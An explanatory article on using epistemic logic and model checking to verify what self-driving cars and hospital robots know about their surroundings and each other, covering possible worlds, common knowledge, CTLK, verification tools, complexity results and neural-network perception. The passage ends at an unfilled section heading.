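# Verifying what AI systems know when they interact with each other and with people, in self-driving cars and hospital robots

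## What it means for a car or a robot to know something

A self-driving car or a hospital robot chooses its actions using information about its surroundings, which include other agents. An agent is any party that observes and acts, such as a car, a robot, a program or a person. Verifying what such a system knows means determining, from outside it, which facts its information establishes, which facts it only assumes, and how much it knows about what the agents around it know. One tool for this is epistemic logic, a formal logic from philosophy for statements about what agents know. It began with G. H. von Wright's work of 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the interpretation that most logicians still use. In the 1980s, computer scientists began using it to analyse networks of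 machines that learn about each other only through messages, which is roughly the situation of two cars at a junction. Some engineers doubt that it is the right tool for cars and robots, and prefer to make a machine safe without determining what it knows. This section introduces the main ideas using a car at a crossing and a robot in a hospital, the kinds of system a University of Surrey researcher used to pose the problem in The National (2023).

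### A crossing with a hidden side road

A self-driving car, A, approaches a crossing that has no traffic lights, and a parked van hides the side road. The side road may be empty, or another car, B, may be coming along it and may or may not give way. Logicians call each of these three possibilities a possible world, meaning one complete way things could be, given what an agent has observed. A can go safely if the road is empty or B gives way, but the cars will collide if A goes and B keeps coming. A's cameras and radar have detected nothing that distinguishes the three worlds, so A does not know that it is safe to go, even if the side road is in fact empty.

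The definition behind that verdict is short. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give it as a formal clause, with K for "knows":

An agent a, such as a car or a robot, knows a statement φ in world w if φ is true in every world that a cannot tell apart from w. In formal notation, where M is the model that contains these worlds, (M, w) ⊨ K_a φ if and only if (M, v) ⊨ φ for every world v that a cannot tell apart from w.

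M is the model, which lists the worlds, the basic facts that hold in each, and, for each agent, which worlds that agent cannot tell apart. The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true at the world on its left. The letter φ stands for any statement, including one about an agent's knowledge, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from allowing such statements. Let "safe" mean "A can go without a collision". At the crossing, K_A safe ("A knows that it is safe") is false, because in one of A's three worlds B keeps coming. "A knows that it is not safe" is also false, because in the other two worlds A can go without a collision.

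Two consequences of the clause matter later. First, whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual world is indistinguishable from itself and so is always on the agent's list. Second, agents know what they do not know. A does not know whether it is safe in any of its three worlds, so it knows that it does not know, and a well-designed car can brake on that basis.

Now suppose B radios A to say that B is on the side road and will give way, and A can rely on the message being true. In dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of epistemic logic that studies how knowledge changes, a truthful public announcement deletes every world in which the announced statement is false (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*). The message therefore deletes the world where the side road is empty and the world where B keeps coming. Only the world where B gives way is left, so A knows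 that it is safe.

A public announcement reaches everybody, and everybody knows that it does. B is worse off because a radio message can get lost, and B cannot see whether this one arrived. The model has to represent this uncertainty, so the world in which B gives way becomes two worlds, one where the message arrived and one where it was lost. For simplicity, we assume that B sends the message exactly when it means to give way.

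| World | Side road | B's message | What A has received | Safe for A to go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no car | none | nothing | yes |
| heard | B, will give way | arrives | the message | yes |
| lost | B, will give way | does not arrive | nothing | yes |
| keeps coming | B, will not give way | none | nothing | no |

If "heard" is the actual world, K_A safe is true, because no other world fits what A has received. B knows its own intentions, which rules out "empty" and "keeps coming", but B cannot tell "heard" from "lost". In "lost", A has received nothing, just as in "empty" and "keeps coming", so A does not know that it is safe. B therefore cannot rule out a world in which K_A safe is false, so K_B K_A safe is false. Statements like this, about one agent's knowledge of another's knowledge, express nested knowledge. In practice, B cannot tell whether A will pull out or wait.

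In the "heard" world, neither car thinks that B will keep coming. But "keeps coming" must stay in the table, because B has to allow for the possibility that A still considers it possible. Fagin and colleagues make the same point with an example in which two players each hold one of three different cards. A player who looks at her own card knows that every deal in which she holds another card is impossible. Those deals must stay in the model because, for all she knows, her opponent still considers them possible.

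A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Fagin and colleagues give the example that even if every driver knows that red means stop, and obeys, a driver will not feel safe unless she also knows that the others know the rule and follow it. In a model, a fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world that can be reached from the actual one by repeatedly stepping to a world that some agent cannot tell apart from the current one. Both cars know that A can go, but this is not common knowledge. From "heard", B's uncertainty leads to "lost", and from "lost", A's uncertainty leads to "keeps coming", where going is not safe.

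### A medicine tray and a changed order

A robot carries a tray of medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. While it is in the corridor, a doctor changes the order, so the tray now holds the wrong dose. The nurse on the ward sees the new order but does nothing, because she believes that the pharmacy has told the robot and that it will turn back by itself. Nobody has told the robot, and it delivers the old medicine.

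The robot believes that the old order stands. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, and unlike knowledge it may be false. To define belief formally, only one part of the clause for K has to change. The worlds that an agent considers possible no longer have to include the actual one. The logicians Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, studied private announcements, where one agent gets information and the others do not consider it possible that anyone has learned anything. The robot is like those other agents. The old order stands in every world it considers possible, and the actual world is not among them.

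The nurse knows that the order has changed, but she wrongly believes that the robot knows it too. A test of her knowledge of the patient, the drug and the dose would not detect this mistake, because she is right about all three.

Car A and the robot both lack a fact on which somebody's safety depends, but only Car A can notice that it lacks one. In *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, Davis and Morgenstern explain why with the example of a person who firmly believes that the world is flat. He does not know that the world is flat, because it isn't, but he also does not know that his belief falls short of knowledge. The principle that agents know what they do not know therefore fails when agents can hold false beliefs. Davis and Morgenstern also observe that nobody can tell whether the sentences in a knowledge base are true by looking at the knowledge base alone. An engineer who inspected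 the robot's memory in the corridor would find a properly signed order, a patient's name and a matching tray, and would have to call the pharmacy to find the fault.

Small changes to the story alter who knows what. Suppose the pharmacy did send the robot the new order, and the nurse assumed so without seeing any confirmation. Her belief would be true, but she would not know it, because her information would be equally consistent with the message never having been sent. Or suppose the pharmacy told the robot and the nurse separately. Both would know about the change, but neither would know that the other knew. In the analysis by Fagin and colleagues, common knowledge comes from a public announcement, which all parties hear while knowing that they are all hearing it. Few hospital information systems deliver messages this way.

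### Information, conclusions and truth

The question "What does the robot know?" combines three questions that need different evidence: what information has reached the system, what the system has concluded from it, and whether that conclusion is true.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish two readings of "knows". On the first, a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. On the second, it knows the fact if it could deduce it from the information available to it. They hold that neither is uniquely correct and that the choice depends on the application. Their analysis, like the clause for K above, uses the second, information-based reading, which counts a great deal as knowledge. Davis and Morgenstern apply a version of it to a mercury thermometer that points to 20 degrees.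 On their version, the thermometer knows that the room is warmer than 10 degrees, because that is true whenever the mercury stands at 20. It also knows that four colours suffice for any planar map, because that is always true.

Under this definition an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which Fagin and colleagues call logical omniscience. The thermometer therefore knows the four-colour theorem, although it has not proved it. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that the observer ascribes this knowledge from outside, and that the agent need not compute anything or be able to answer questions about what it "knows". They are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires, and they concede that nobody can hope to build logically omniscient robots. This external notion is not enough for a machine that has to act on its knowledge.

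*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) models cars that settle right of way among themselves by radio. Each car has a local state, the part of the system's state it has access to, which in this model is its memory and its current sensor reading. At a minimum, the sensor reading includes whether the car is at the front of its queue, which lane it is in, and which way it wants to leave. Lidar, radar or cameras can add more. A car knows a statement if the statement is true at every point, in every possible course of events, where the car would have the same local state. This definition sets an upper limit on what a car can know. If two situations give a car the same memory and the same readings, no improvement to its software will let it tell them apart. When a van blocks the car's view and the radio is silent, the only remedies are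 to get more information or to slow down.

A system can conclude less than its information supports, or more. Car A may receive B's message and never use it, for example because its planning software discards messages in a format it does not recognise. K_A safe is then true under the definition, because the information has reached A, but A sits at the line as if nothing had arrived. Concluding too much is more dangerous. A's software may find no car in the camera image and record that the side road has no car on it, when the image supports only the weaker statement that A sees no car. Nothing in the record shows that it goes beyond A's information.

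Whether a machine's conclusion is true depends on the road or the pharmacy, so inspecting the machine cannot settle it. A true conclusion is also weak evidence of knowledge. If side roads are empty nineteen times out of twenty, a car that always records "no car" behind parked vans will be right on nineteen approaches in twenty, and an engineer who checks its records against what was really there will rate it highly. But the car did not know the answer on any of those approaches, because it also recorded "no car" on the one where B was coming.

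The answers to all three questions depend on which worlds someone has chosen to list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard epistemic logic assumes its basic statements cover everything the agent might consider, and so leaves out the case where a new one comes up. None of the four worlds in the table contains a child who runs out from behind the van. A proof that K_A safe holds once B's message arrives is valid for those four worlds, but it doesn't cover the case where a child runs out.

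### Why other agents make the checking harder

To check what a single machine in an empty building knows, a verifier needs the machine's local state and a good description of the building. Car B adds a second local state, which car A cannot see. The verifier may not see it either, because another manufacturer may have built B or a person may be driving it. The nurse has no log file, and the verifier cannot tell from her behaviour whether she knows that the robot has the new order or wrongly believes it, because she leaves the tray alone in both cases. Only asking her, or an accident, would reveal the difference.

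Some events change only what agents know about each other. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob each hold a red card and see only their own. Ann tells Bob the colour of hers, so Bob knows both cards, while Ann still knows only her own. Bob then leaves his card face down and goes out for a moment. When he returns, he still knows both cards, but he no longer knows whether Ann knows his, since she may have looked. The worlds "heard" and "lost" differ in the same way. Every vehicle has the same position and intentions in both, so a verifier who recorded only positions and speeds could not tell them apart and would miss the only thing that decides whether A should move.

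Small differences between sensors can damage common knowledge as much as a lost message can. Davis and Morgenstern compare two digital thermometers in a room at 25.87 degrees. One rounds down to the whole degree and shows 25, while the other rounds to the nearest degree and shows 26. The first can infer that the second shows 25 or 26, and so that the second places the temperature somewhere between 24.5 and 26.5. Another level of reasoning about what each device knows of the other widens the range to between 24 and 27, and it keeps widening at every level. The two devices therefore have no common knowledge about the temperature at all, although each is accurate and knows how the other works. Two cars have the same problem if their perception systems (the sensors and software that turn raw signals into statements about the surroundings) draw the line between "near" and "far" a metre apart.

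Knowledge also changes with every message, and with every failure to send one. The standard illustration is the muddy children puzzle, which Fagin and colleagues work through in detail. Each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads, but can't see their own. Their father tells them all that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows the state of their own forehead. The children answer truthfully and simultaneously. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both answer "No" the first time, because each sees mud on the other. Alice can then reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered "Yes", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about himself. With three children, there are eight worlds at the start. The father's statement removes the world with no mud, and the first round of "No" removes the three worlds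 with exactly one muddy child. If k children are muddy, they all find out at the kth question.

Alice and Bob could each see that at least one child was muddy before their father said so. His statement changed what Alice knew about Bob's knowledge, even though it added no new fact about the mud, and that change made their later answers informative. Without his statement, they would answer "No" forever.

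The meaning of silence at the crossing also depends on the rules that the silent car follows. If messages never got lost, and A knew that every car about to give way announces itself, then silence would remove the world "lost" and leave A with an empty road or a B that keeps coming. If messages do get lost, silence removes only "heard". Older cars without a radio add to the doubt, because they may give way without being able to announce it. Alpturer and colleagues find that they can treat a failed transmitter and a missing one in essentially the same way. A can also learn from a car that waits. If A knows that B drives on whenever B knows the way is clear, then A can tell from B's waiting that B does not know it. A snapshot of A's memory is therefore not enough for the verifier, because the same silence in the same memory amounts to different knowledge under different rules of the road. The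 verifier also has to know which rules the other cars follow and what A knows about them.

Knowledge can also be nested. B's message lets A know that it is safe. If A acknowledges the message and the acknowledgement arrives, B knows that A knows. But A does not know that the acknowledgement arrived, so A does not know that B knows that A knows. A further acknowledgement from B would tell A this if it arrived, but B would not know that it had. Halpern and Moses show that each delivered message can add at most one such level, and that no number of messages yields common knowledge where delivery is not guaranteed. A verifier cannot check infinitely many levels, and it cannot safely stop at whichever level is convenient, because different tasks need different depths. In the muddy children puzzle, k muddy children need k levels of "everyone knows", and with k − 1 they never find out that they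 are muddy.

The number of possible worlds is also a practical problem. Ten hidden side roads with three possibilities each make 59,049 worlds before anyone has sent a message, and each message that may or may not have arrived can double the number of worlds in which it was sent. Researchers and engineers have responded in five ways. The first is to prove what each agent can come to know, from a mathematical model of all the agents together or from the code they run, as Alpturer and colleagues do for cars with radios. The second is to check that the machine always makes a defensible decision given its beliefs, whether or not they are true. The third is to use degrees of belief, because some researchers doubt that a sensor ever rules a world out completely. The University of Manchester's *Building safer AI for cars and medical devices* (2025) describes a technique of this kind, which lets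 an AI system report how confident it is. The fourth, for decisions made by a trained neural network that keeps no list of beliefs, is to search inside the network for the information it has picked up. The fifth, used by some safety engineers, is to put simple checks around the machine that stop it from doing harm whether or not it knows what is behind the van.

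## Proving what agents know from a model of the whole system

If an agent's knowledge is the information in its local state, anyone with a complete description of how a system can behave can calculate what each agent knows at every moment. To find out whether car A knows the crossing is safe, a verifier lists the situations that can arise, groups those in which A has the same memory and sensor readings, and checks whether the crossing is safe in every situation in the group. The verifier can do this without guessing at the reasoning inside A's planning software.

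A strong argument for this approach over road tests alone is that an exhaustive list of situations includes rare combinations of events that may never occur in testing, such as a message that gets lost just as B speeds up. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a prediction that a self-driving car would have to drive billions of miles in realistic conditions before anyone could be confident in its safety statistics.

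Model checking is the automatic checking of a property over every state a model can reach. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) traces its use for statements about knowledge to Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi, who proposed in 1991 that such statements be checked against a model instead of derived from axioms.

### Interpreted systems and CTLK

The models are interpreted systems, in which every agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, and a protocol that lists the actions it may take in each local state. The environment, meaning everything outside the agents, has these too. A global state is a snapshot of the system, with one local state for each agent and one for the environment. At each step, the agents and the environment act simultaneously, and a transition function determines the next global state. A run, or possible course of events, is a sequence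 of global states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions.

The possible worlds are now the reachable global states, those that occur in at least one run. As in the definition Alpturer and colleagues use, K_a φ holds in a global state g if φ holds in every reachable global state where agent a has the same local state as in g.

Engineers can state requirements for such a system in CTLK, which combines K with a logic of time called CTL (computation tree logic). CTL treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. AG φ means that φ holds in every state of every run from now on. EF φ means that at least one run leads to a state where φ holds, and A(φ U ψ) means that on every run ψ eventually holds and φ holds until then. CTLK also has an operator for common knowledge.

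Lomuscio and Penczek illustrate CTLK with two trains that share a tunnel, where a controller's signals admit one train at a time. Whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not:

AG(train 1 in tunnel → K_1 train 2 not in tunnel)

When train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not, even without a view of the tunnel, because the controller's rules exclude every global state with both trains inside. When train 1 is outside, it does not know whether train 2 is in the tunnel. This is true even at the start, when both trains are away, because train 1's local state is "away" then and will be "away" again later while train 2 is in the tunnel.

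### Checking the crossing by hand

A small interpreted system is enough to model the crossing. A's local state is "silent" if no message has arrived and "heard" if one has. B's is "absent", "giving way" or "coming", where "absent" stands for an empty side road. The environment is the radio link, which at each step either delivers or loses whatever B sends. A waits while silent and enters the crossing once it has heard a message. If B is giving way, it stands still and repeats its message at every step. If B is coming, it drives through, and the side road is empty one step later. No other car arrives. A always starts silent, B can start in any of its three local states, and a run ends when A enters.

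A's two local states and B's three make six combinations, of which four are reachable. These four match the worlds in the earlier table, except that "lost" now also covers the moment before B's first message arrives.

| Global state | A's local state | B's local state | What can happen next | Safe for A to go? | Does A know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | silent | absent | stays "empty" | yes | no |
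| lost | silent | giving way | "lost" again, or "heard" | yes | no |
| keeps coming | silent | coming | "empty" | no | no |
| heard | heard | giving way | A enters | yes | yes |

The requirement "whenever A goes, A knows the crossing is safe" becomes AG(A goes → K_A safe), where "A goes" is true in any state where A's protocol has it enter. The only such state is "heard". The crossing is safe in that state, and A's local state is "heard" in no other reachable state, so A knows the crossing is safe and the requirement holds.

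The proof depends on the table leaving out two combinations, in which A has heard the message but the side road is empty or B is coming. If B can change its decision while its message is on its way, A can hear the message while B is coming. A cannot tell this state from "heard", so it does not know in either state that the crossing is safe, and the requirement fails. The original result therefore applies only if B does what its message said it would do.

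A car that never moves would also satisfy the requirement. An engineer should therefore add a second requirement that A eventually goes, A(true U A goes). This model fails it because, if the side road is empty, A never receives a message and waits forever. To meet both requirements, A needs another source of information, such as a view past the van from further forward.

Dropping the K from this requirement never changes the verdict. A's decision depends only on its local state, so if A goes in one state, it goes in every state it cannot tell apart from that one. If going is safe in every reachable state where A goes, then A knows that it is safe. An engineer who wants only this guarantee can therefore check the plain temporal formula AG(A goes → safe) and does not need a logic of knowledge. Knowledge operators are needed when a requirement concerns what another agent knows, or what an agent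 must not find out. For example, K_B K_A safe is still false in "heard", and no formula about positions and messages expresses this directly.

The same method finds the fault in the medicine delivery. The robot's local state contains the order it collected, and the robot must know that this order is current whenever it hands over a tray. This requirement fails in a run where the robot collects the tray, the doctor changes the order, and the robot then delivers the tray. It still fails if the robot asks the pharmacy for confirmation at the bedside, because the doctor can change the order just after the pharmacy replies. It holds if the pharmacy also blocks changes between its reply and the handover, because the system can then never reach a state in which the robot hands over an outdated order.

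The nurse is harder to model. Her protocol would have to specify what she does when she sees a changed order and a robot on its way, and an engineer cannot look that up. Wang and Pinto note that engineers can model machines because they design them, and can model the physical environment from knowledge of the application. They consider people considerably harder to model because behavioural, psychological and social factors are hard to formalise. If the model assumes that the nurse always phones the pharmacy, the proof applies only to a ward where she does.

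### How a model checker finds the states where K holds

Two of the main tools are MCMAS, developed by Alessio Lomuscio and Franco Raimondi, and MCK, developed by Ron van der Meyden and his colleagues. An MCMAS user describes each agent's variables, actions, protocol and rules for changing state in a dedicated programming language, and adds the CTLK formulas to check. MCMAS reports whether each formula holds and can produce a counterexample when one fails.

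Both tools can work symbolically, handling whole sets of states as logical formulas instead of going through states one at a time. Three bits are enough to describe the crossing. Let a be true if A has heard the message, b if B is coming and c if B is giving way. If b and c are both false, the side road is empty. MCMAS would check AG(A goes → K_A safe) as follows.

1. It encodes the initial states, in which A is silent and B is in any of its three local states. The formula for this set is ¬a ∧ ¬(b ∧ c).
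2. It adds every state that one step can lead to, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first pass adds "heard" (a true, b false, c true) and the second adds nothing, so the tool now has the four reachable states.
3. It finds the reachable states where "safe" is false. There is one, "keeps coming".
4. It finds every reachable state in which A has the same local state as in one of those. A's local state is the bit a, which is false in "keeps coming", so the result is "empty", "lost" and "keeps coming".
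5. It removes these from the reachable states. What remains, "heard", is the set of states where K_A safe is true.
6. It looks for reachable states where A goes and K_A safe is false. There are none, so the requirement holds from every initial state.

To check nested knowledge, the tool uses the result of one calculation in the next. K_A safe is false in "empty", "lost" and "keeps coming". B has the same local state in "lost" as in "heard", so applying step 4 to B collects all four states, and K_B K_A safe is true in none of them. To check common knowledge, the tool starts with the states where the fact is false and keeps adding states that some agent cannot tell apart from one already in the set. When no more can be added, the fact is common knowledge in the states outside the set.

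The tool stores each formula as an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the bits in a fixed order and merges identical branches. For a given order, each formula has exactly one diagram in reduced form, so the tool can check whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams. A small diagram can represent a huge set. Lomuscio and Penczek put the usual limit for MCMAS at around 10^12 reachable global states, depending on the example, which is roughly the number of combinations of 40 yes-or-no variables. The 59,049 worlds of ten hidden side roads are well within this limit, but a detailed street scene may exceed it.

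VerICS, a tool from the Polish Academy of Sciences, can instead encode all runs up to some length k as one logical formula and pass it to a solver that searches for a violation. VerICS can handle some models with as many as 10^50 states, typically with k between 10 and 40. But finding no violation in runs up to length k does not prove that longer runs are safe.

Researchers have used these tools mostly on protocols, not vehicles. A common example is the dining cryptographers, in which three diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill. If one has, the specification requires the other two to learn that somebody at the table paid, but not who. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, report that model checkers can verify versions with eight or more diners and about 10^36 states.

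### The cost of memory

In the crossing model, A has almost no memory, because its local state records only whether a message has arrived. Suppose instead that A counts steps and has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has observed. At the start, A considers all three situations on the side road possible. If one step passes without a message, any B that was coming has already driven through, so either the road is empty or B is giving way and its message got lost. Both are safe, so A knows that it can go. With perfect recall but no clock, A cannot draw this conclusion, because it does not notice a step that leaves its observations unchanged.

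Memory can therefore change the verdict on the same model, but checking it takes a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019) gives the exact complexity. When agents know only what they can infer from their current local state and do not count steps, checking a CTLK formula takes time polynomial in the number of states, as it does for CTL, which has no knowledge operators. This result applies to models that list every state explicitly. Engineers usually describe a model compactly, as a program with variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

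With perfect recall, the memory needed for checking depends on alternation depth, which is the number of times a formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's, counting the first operator as one. K_A safe has depth 1 and K_B K_A safe has depth 2. Checking takes polynomial space at depth 1, exponential space at depth 2 and doubly exponential space at depth 3, and each further switch adds another exponential. Memory use grows because the checker has to record, alongside each state, the set of states that each agent still considers possible. With four states and two agents, there are at most 4 × 2^8 = 1,024 combinations. For depth 2, the checker treats these combinations as the states of a new model and repeats the construction, which raises the upper bound to 2^2058, a number with 620 digits. Only a handful of these occur at the crossing. However, the paper proves matching lower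 bounds, so no algorithm can avoid this growth on every model.

If formulas can also contain common knowledge, no algorithm can settle every case with perfect recall, even for finite models (van der Meyden and Shilov, 1999, *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall*). *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) identifies combinations of time, knowledge and probability that no algorithm can check in general.

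Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas about what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do, such as "A and B together can get A across without a collision". No algorithm can check every ATL formula when agents see only part of the system's state and remember everything they have seen. Other researchers had announced this result on the basis of unpublished work by Yannakakis, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Tiplea, 2011) gives a formal proof. It shows how to turn any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a system of agents in which an ATL formula is true exactly when the machine runs for ever. An algorithm that could check every such formula would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result concerns formulas about strategies, so it does not rule out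 checking K_A safe for a car with perfect recall.

### Making the checking affordable

Because real machines have finite memory, the simplest response is to add a step counter or a short log to A's local state and use the method that takes less computation, though this adds states to the model. With a counter that distinguishes the first step from later ones, A knows after one silent step that it can go, just as it does with perfect recall. A short log can only understate what an agent with a longer log would know. This error is safe when A must know something before it acts, but dangerous when A must not know something. For example, if a model lets a hospital robot remember only one delivery, a check might "prove" that the robot cannot work out a patient's diagnosis, although a month of deliveries would reveal it.

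Another option is to restrict the formulas. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* studies a logic of knowledge and past time for agents that count steps and remember everything. Positive specifications are roughly those that require agents to know things and never require ignorance, such as "A goes only if it knows the crossing is safe". Checking them takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested. Checking negative specifications, such as privacy requirements, takes exponential time.

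Checking strategies also becomes possible again when researchers restrict who sees what. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows this for classes such as systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents form an order and each sees at least as much as the next. This might suit a hospital where a central server sees everything the robots see, but it doesn't suit the crossing, because A and B each have information that the other lacks.

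The last approach is to shrink the model. One technique skips runs that differ only in the order of actions that do not affect each other. By the formulas that Lomuscio and Penczek report, it cuts the model for ten trains and one tunnel from more than 2,048 states to 39. For the dining cryptographers, the same technique had negligible benefits with CTLK formulas. Abstraction, a more general technique, merges similar local states and actions into coarser ones, so that every run of the real system has a counterpart in the smaller model. Suppose a requirement covers all runs and demands that an agent know something, as AG(A goes → K_A safe) does. If it holds in the smaller model, it holds in the original. If it fails in the smaller model, the merging may have caused the failure, and the engineer has to investigate.

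### Conclusions that the agent never draws

The standard objection to this approach is that it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything its information implies. This matters most when a machine has to act on what it "knows". Suppose the robot's local state contains the patient's weight, the dose on the tray and a table of maximum doses, which together imply that the dose is too high. A model checker will report that the robot knows the dose is too high, even if the robot's program never compares the numbers.

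The objection does not affect negative results, such as a proof that A does not know the crossing is safe, because no software can supply information that A's local state lacks. For positive results, Fagin and colleagues propose algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent's local state includes an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether a statement is true. The agent knows the statement only if the algorithm answers "yes". A robot that never compares the dose with the table would answer "don't know", which is intuitively right. But the verifier now has to show that the algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly, so much of the proof is about the program's code instead of the model.

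*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how deeply agents can reason about each other. Each agent has a depth, and it can know a statement only if its depth is at least the number of nested knowledge operators in the statement. B needs depth 0 to know a plain fact about the road, and depth 1 to know that A knows the crossing is safe. With k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must have depth at least k − 1 and must know that it does, so with three muddy children the child needs at least depth 2. Public announcements use up depth, and an agent without enough depth for an announcement cannot tell whether it took place.

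Depth limits help with requirements such as K_B K_A safe, because a designer can work out how much B's software must reason about other agents. They do not solve the dose problem. Comparing two numbers involves no nested knowledge, so even an agent of depth 0 counts as knowing the result. Arthaud and Rinard also discuss work that limits the number of inference steps or the computational complexity of an agent's inferences, which is closer to what the robot needs.

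### Agents that see through a neural network

So far, the local states have been simple variables that a programmer chose. In a self-driving car, a trained neural network produces much of the local state from camera images, and no programmer has written down which scenes lead to which output. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) extends interpreted systems to cover this case. In a neural interpreted system, an agent's local state has a private part and a percept. A neural network computes the percept from the agent's local state and the state of the environment, and ordinary programmed rules then choose the action.

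The method works for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, such as the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable can select between each unit's two cases, so the networks, the rules and the physics of the system can be written as one large set of linear constraints. A standard optimisation program then searches for an initial state that violates the requirement. If it finds none, the requirement holds.

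In the case study, two aircraft are on course for a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Each aircraft has a prototype collision-avoidance system called VerticalCAS, which gives its pilot an instruction every second. The system has nine neural networks, one for each possible previous instruction, each with four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 units and nine outputs. The test encounters begin 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with one climbing, the other descending, and less than 100 feet of height between them. Akintunde and colleagues check whether the first pilot has a strategy that guarantees a safe height difference after k seconds, and whether the second pilot cannot prevent one. They allow each pilot two choices per second, which gives up to four joint choices each second and 1,024 sequences over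 five seconds.

The limit of k seconds is essential. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, by the same group, proves that without a time limit, even whether a neural agent can reach a given state is undecidable. The 2020 paper shows that the problem with a time limit is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

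Two features of this work limit what it can establish about the crossing. Its specification language has no K operator, so the tool checks what pilots can achieve but not what they know. Its networks also receive four exact numbers describing the encounter, whereas a car's network receives an image with many thousands of values.

The definition of knowledge still applies to such a system, and it sets a very demanding standard for perception. If the planner receives only the network's report, then a single wrong "no car" means that the car does not know the side road is empty in any scene that gives it the same local state, as with the car that always recorded "no car" behind parked vans. Camera networks do make mistakes, so in a realistic model the car would hardly ever know from the report alone that the road is empty.

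Later work extends the method to systems with arbitrarily many agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) reduces these to systems with a bounded number of agents and tests the approach on a game about guarding. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) handles networks with memory and, for the first time, requirements with no time limit. Its method searches for either a run that violates the requirement and ends in a loop, or a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and guarantees the requirement. The method cannot succeed on every system, because the general problem is undecidable. It also verifies time-limited requirements about ten times faster than earlier tools. The test environments come from standard software libraries for training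 agents and are far simpler than a street.

Other researchers do not require the network to always be right. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's errors on sample data into a bound on its errors that holds with a chosen probability. The bounds differ between regions of the state space because perception is less accurate in some regions. A symbolic tool calculates which states the system could reach if the errors stay within these bounds. The method worked on a simulated car climbing a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. Its guarantee is probabilistic, so it does not show that the car knows anything in the sense of K. The guarantee also depends on the sample data resembling the conditions in which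 the car drives.

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) concludes that neural perception, symbolic reasoning and whole-system guarantees are still hard to connect in open environments with current techniques, and that verifying a whole system end to end is computationally intractable. It recommends proving each module correct under stated assumptions about the others. At the crossing, a model checker could prove that A goes only when its perception system reports a clear road, and that going is then safe if the report is true. Separate evidence would be needed to show whether the report is true when a van is in the way.

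## Proving what agents can learn from a program's code

A model checker works on a model that an engineer has written by hand, so its proof covers the real machine only if the software behaves as the model does. Some researchers therefore analyze the program's code itself. They mark each variable with the agents that can observe it, then work out what each agent can infer about the variables it cannot observe.

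Boureanu (2024), in *Epistemic Verification of Information-Flow Properties in Programs*, explains the idea with two threads, parts of a program that run side by side. One thread observes a variable x and the other observes y. The program sets x to the value of y plus 5, written x := y + 5. If the first thread knows the code, it can subtract 5 from x and learn y. On this approach, an agent knows whatever follows from the values it can see and the code that produced them.

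Computer security researchers have long studied such leaks under the name of information flow. Boureanu is interested in richer questions, such as what one thread learns about another thread's knowledge. Most model checkers for knowledge build their formulas from yes-or-no statements, but programs also compute with numbers and text. To handle these, she and her colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be made true.

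### The 2017 method and its limits

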